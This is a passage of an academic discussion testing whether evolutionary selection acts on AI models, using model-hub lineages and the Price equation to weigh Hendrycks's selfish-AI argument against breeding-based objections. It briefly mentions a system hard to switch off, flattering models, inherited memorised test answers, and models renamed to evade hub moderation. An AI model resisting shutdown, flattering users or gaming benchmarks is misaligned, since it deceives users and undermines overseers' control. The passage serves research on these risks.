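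Comparing traits would help test the sceptic's view. Suppose *S* is 10 points for two traits, one with a slope of 0.9 and the other with a slope of 0.1. The breeder's equation predicts that selection will raise the first by 9 points and the second by 1. If developers can add whatever is popular, both traits may rise by a similar amount, because neither has to be inherited from a popular parent.

Quantization already supports the sceptic's view. It spreads through new conversions, so a forecast based on inheritance would have missed its growth, while one based on demand for smaller files could have predicted it. The inheritance-based forecast may do better for traits that are hard to add or remove, such as tokenizers and the value biases that reward models inherit from their base models.

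A fair forecast would have to be published before the outcome was known. A researcher could fit the rules to models uploaded before a set date and predict the traits of later derivatives, leaving out new base models. Licences could be checked from tags, but measuring refusal rates would require testing thousands of models. The dataset of Laufer and colleagues contains tens of thousands of fine-tunes with a recorded grandparent, although many belong to a few large families. If a forecast failed only in Qwen's family, that would be stronger evidence about Alibaba than about selection in general.

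The main studies of the hub do not include this test. Laufer and colleagues describe the direction of past changes. Bhandari and colleagues forecast the growth of individual models rather than traits. Their forecast for DeepSeek-R1 failed, but forecasts of traits may do better because they average over many models.

### Traits that spread without serving users

Finding a trait that brings a model more derivatives without benefiting the people who choose it would directly support Hendrycks's fourth step. Boudry would expect such traits to stay rare, because users and developers will select against them once they notice them. Müller and colleagues would expect such traits to appear repeatedly wherever copying is easy and nobody controls it.

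This test can't refute either view unless the researcher defines "benefit" beforehand. If people like a flattering chatbot, Boudry can say that they are breeding chatbots for flattery, much as tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. If a model spreads only because it is useful, its behaviour can still count as selfish under Hendrycks's definition. One workable rule would be to say that a trait benefits users only if people who have tried models with and without it for a month prefer to keep the model that has it.

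A researcher could then make pairs of fine-tunes that do equally well on ordinary tasks but differ in how often they agree with a user's false statements, say 20 percent of the time versus 60 percent. If the more agreeable versions have more derivatives although users showed no preference for them in the month-long trial, the trait has spread without serving users. The derivatives must also inherit the trait, or the effect will end after one generation. If the advantage disappears as users gain experience, or if developers regularly train the flattery out, the result favours Boudry's view.

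The Open LLM Leaderboard comes closest to a real case, because some derivatives inherited memorised test answers that almost nobody who built on their parent models wanted. Hugging Face then replaced the tests, as a breeder would replace a bad selection criterion. The episode suggests that an unwanted trait can spread for a time even when people make all the choices, and that people can correct the mistake. The evidence is incomplete because no study has measured whether inflated scores led people to build more derivatives of a model.

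Müller and colleagues' claim about imperfect control leads to another test. Suppose a hub has 100 models with some forbidden trait, and half of them have names that reveal it. The hub searches for those names and removes 45 of the 50 models that have them, along with 5 of the other 50. Models whose names do not reveal the trait now make up 90 percent of the 50 that remain. The removal has selected for concealment, although no uploader changed anything.

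Uploaders could produce the same result by giving new models less revealing names. This would be deliberate evasion, and it would belong to the transmission term in the Price equation. With snapshots from before and after a removal, a researcher could separate models that survived from those that uploaders renamed. On Boudry's view, most of the change should come from renaming, while Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotics implies that survival has a substantial effect. The census by 10a Labs cannot test this, because its keyword searches missed the models whose trait was hidden.

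### Effects that survive correction

A trait's apparent advantage may come from a famous developer, a place on the trending list or one busy repackager. To meet Hendrycks's stricter condition, the trait must still have an effect after a researcher corrects for exposure and uploader. Boudry's account requires the same, because breeders must choose models by a trait to breed for it. If the effect disappears, neither account explains the trait's spread, and fame or chance probably does.

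An effect that survives would show that people respond to the trait, or to something closely tied to it, but not whether breeding or ecology is the better comparison. Differences between uploaders are more informative about that. Suppose that *b*, the typical preference in the formula with uploader effects, is 0.3, so the typical uploader makes about 35 percent more derivatives from models with the trait than from others. If individual uploaders' departures from *b*, written *b*ᵤ, have a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every uploader favours the trait. If *b* is zero and the standard deviation is 1, uploaders have strong preferences, some for the trait and some against it.

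Boudry's comparison with dog breeds implies the second pattern for most traits. A general pressure towards selfish traits implies the first, and it should hold even among uploaders with different purposes. But agreement among uploaders would not be enough to prove such a pressure, because nearly everyone also prefers models that are cheap to run. The trait would also have to be one that doesn't benefit users.

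Wu and colleagues' program gives some indirect evidence. It predicted popularity less well across types of account than within a single type, but still better than guessing, so different types of uploader seem to succeed partly for the same reasons and partly for different ones. Most of this evidence concerns features such as size and documentation, though, and little of it concerns how the models behave.

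Researchers have tried only parts of the correction. Shen and Sood, for example, experimented with the popularity counts of software packages. None of the main studies of derivatives combines a behavioural trait, a correction for exposure and separate preferences for each uploader. Refusal rates would be a good trait to study first, because researchers can measure them directly and 10a Labs has already identified thousands of models in which they should be low.

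### From hubs to centrally trained systems

The most capable ("frontier") AI systems mostly come from a few companies that keep the weights private. Outsiders can't publish derivatives of these systems on a hub, so the companies decide what the next version will be like. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

Hendrycks counts a new system as resembling an old one if its developers reuse data, designs or training methods, even when they start from random weights. His argument therefore does not require copying of that kind. A system that starts from random weights has no parent under the starting-weights rule, so a researcher would need another definition of descent before applying the methods developed for hubs.

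#### What carries over

Inheritance through weights should carry over best, because companies also fine-tune base models. However, Christian and colleagues' results for reward models suggest that inheritance is weaker in systems with more fine-tuning data. Hitchhiking should carry over too. If a company reuses a dataset because it improves programming, an unnoticed bias in the same data can reach every later model.

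Companies also choose among versions by score, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. This is breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but it can still favour a trait that raises the score without making the model more useful. Experiments with open models could measure this effect, and the results could also guide companies that use similar tests.

#### What does not carry over

The hub's estimates of reproductive success do not transfer to models that companies sell access to. Hub users often choose models that are small, easy to convert and free to alter, whereas a company's customers never handle the weights. The direction of selection may also differ, since some hub users want a model that never refuses, while a bank that buys access to a chatbot may prefer one that refuses too often over one that embarrasses it.

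The number of selectors matters too. Boudry expects the variety of users to prevent convergence on a single type, but this is less reassuring in a market where a few large companies compete on the same benchmarks. On the other hand, a few companies can coordinate, test thoroughly and withdraw a bad model, none of which is practical for thousands of uploaders. Hendrycks writes that anyone who expects selection to be weak must argue that AI will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that competition will be limited. Frontier companies have few separate base models, which suggests weaker selection, but they also release new versions often and compete hard, which suggests stronger selection.

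There are also too few frontier systems for the usual statistics. If five companies each released a chain of ten models, there would be 45 parent–child links in five families. With a correlation of 0.3 within families, these would provide about as much information as 13 independent links. And if each model has exactly one successor, reproductive success does not vary among the parents, so the Price equation's selection term is zero.

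Selection could then act through persistence instead. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a simulation in which units that alter their own surroundings can evolve without reproducing. Hendrycks's example of a system that is hard to switch off is similar. Researchers could study this kind of selection by comparing how long companies keep different models in service and checking whether the models customers depend on most outlast better ones. Data from a model hub cannot show this, because old files can remain there at almost no cost.

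The unit of selection may differ as well. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that in AI development "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Müller and colleagues discuss, more closely resembles the lineages on a hub. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write an altered version and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people set the tasks that decide which agents have offspring.

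#### Lineages around frontier systems

Selection closer to the kind seen on hubs may occur in the instructions, stored memories and tools that developers give to agents built on frontier models. These can be copied and altered while the model's weights stay the same. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. The paper proposes checking AI systems for five properties, which are the ability to create new instances without human help, lasting changes that later versions inherit, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as web browsers or cloud computers.

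Open-weight models on a hub clearly have inherited changes and variation, and they are probably under some selection. But most of them depend on people to make and publish new versions. A frontier company's agents could instead have broad access to outside resources and some ability to start new instances, but few inherited changes. Estimates of selection on a hub would therefore be of little use for judging the risk from such agents, even if the estimates were perfectly accurate.

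Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for instructions, memories, tools, adapters and merges. With these records, a company could calculate the slope between successive versions, count how many agents descend from each one and publish a forecast for the next generation. Outsiders could check the forecast only if the company gave them access to the records.
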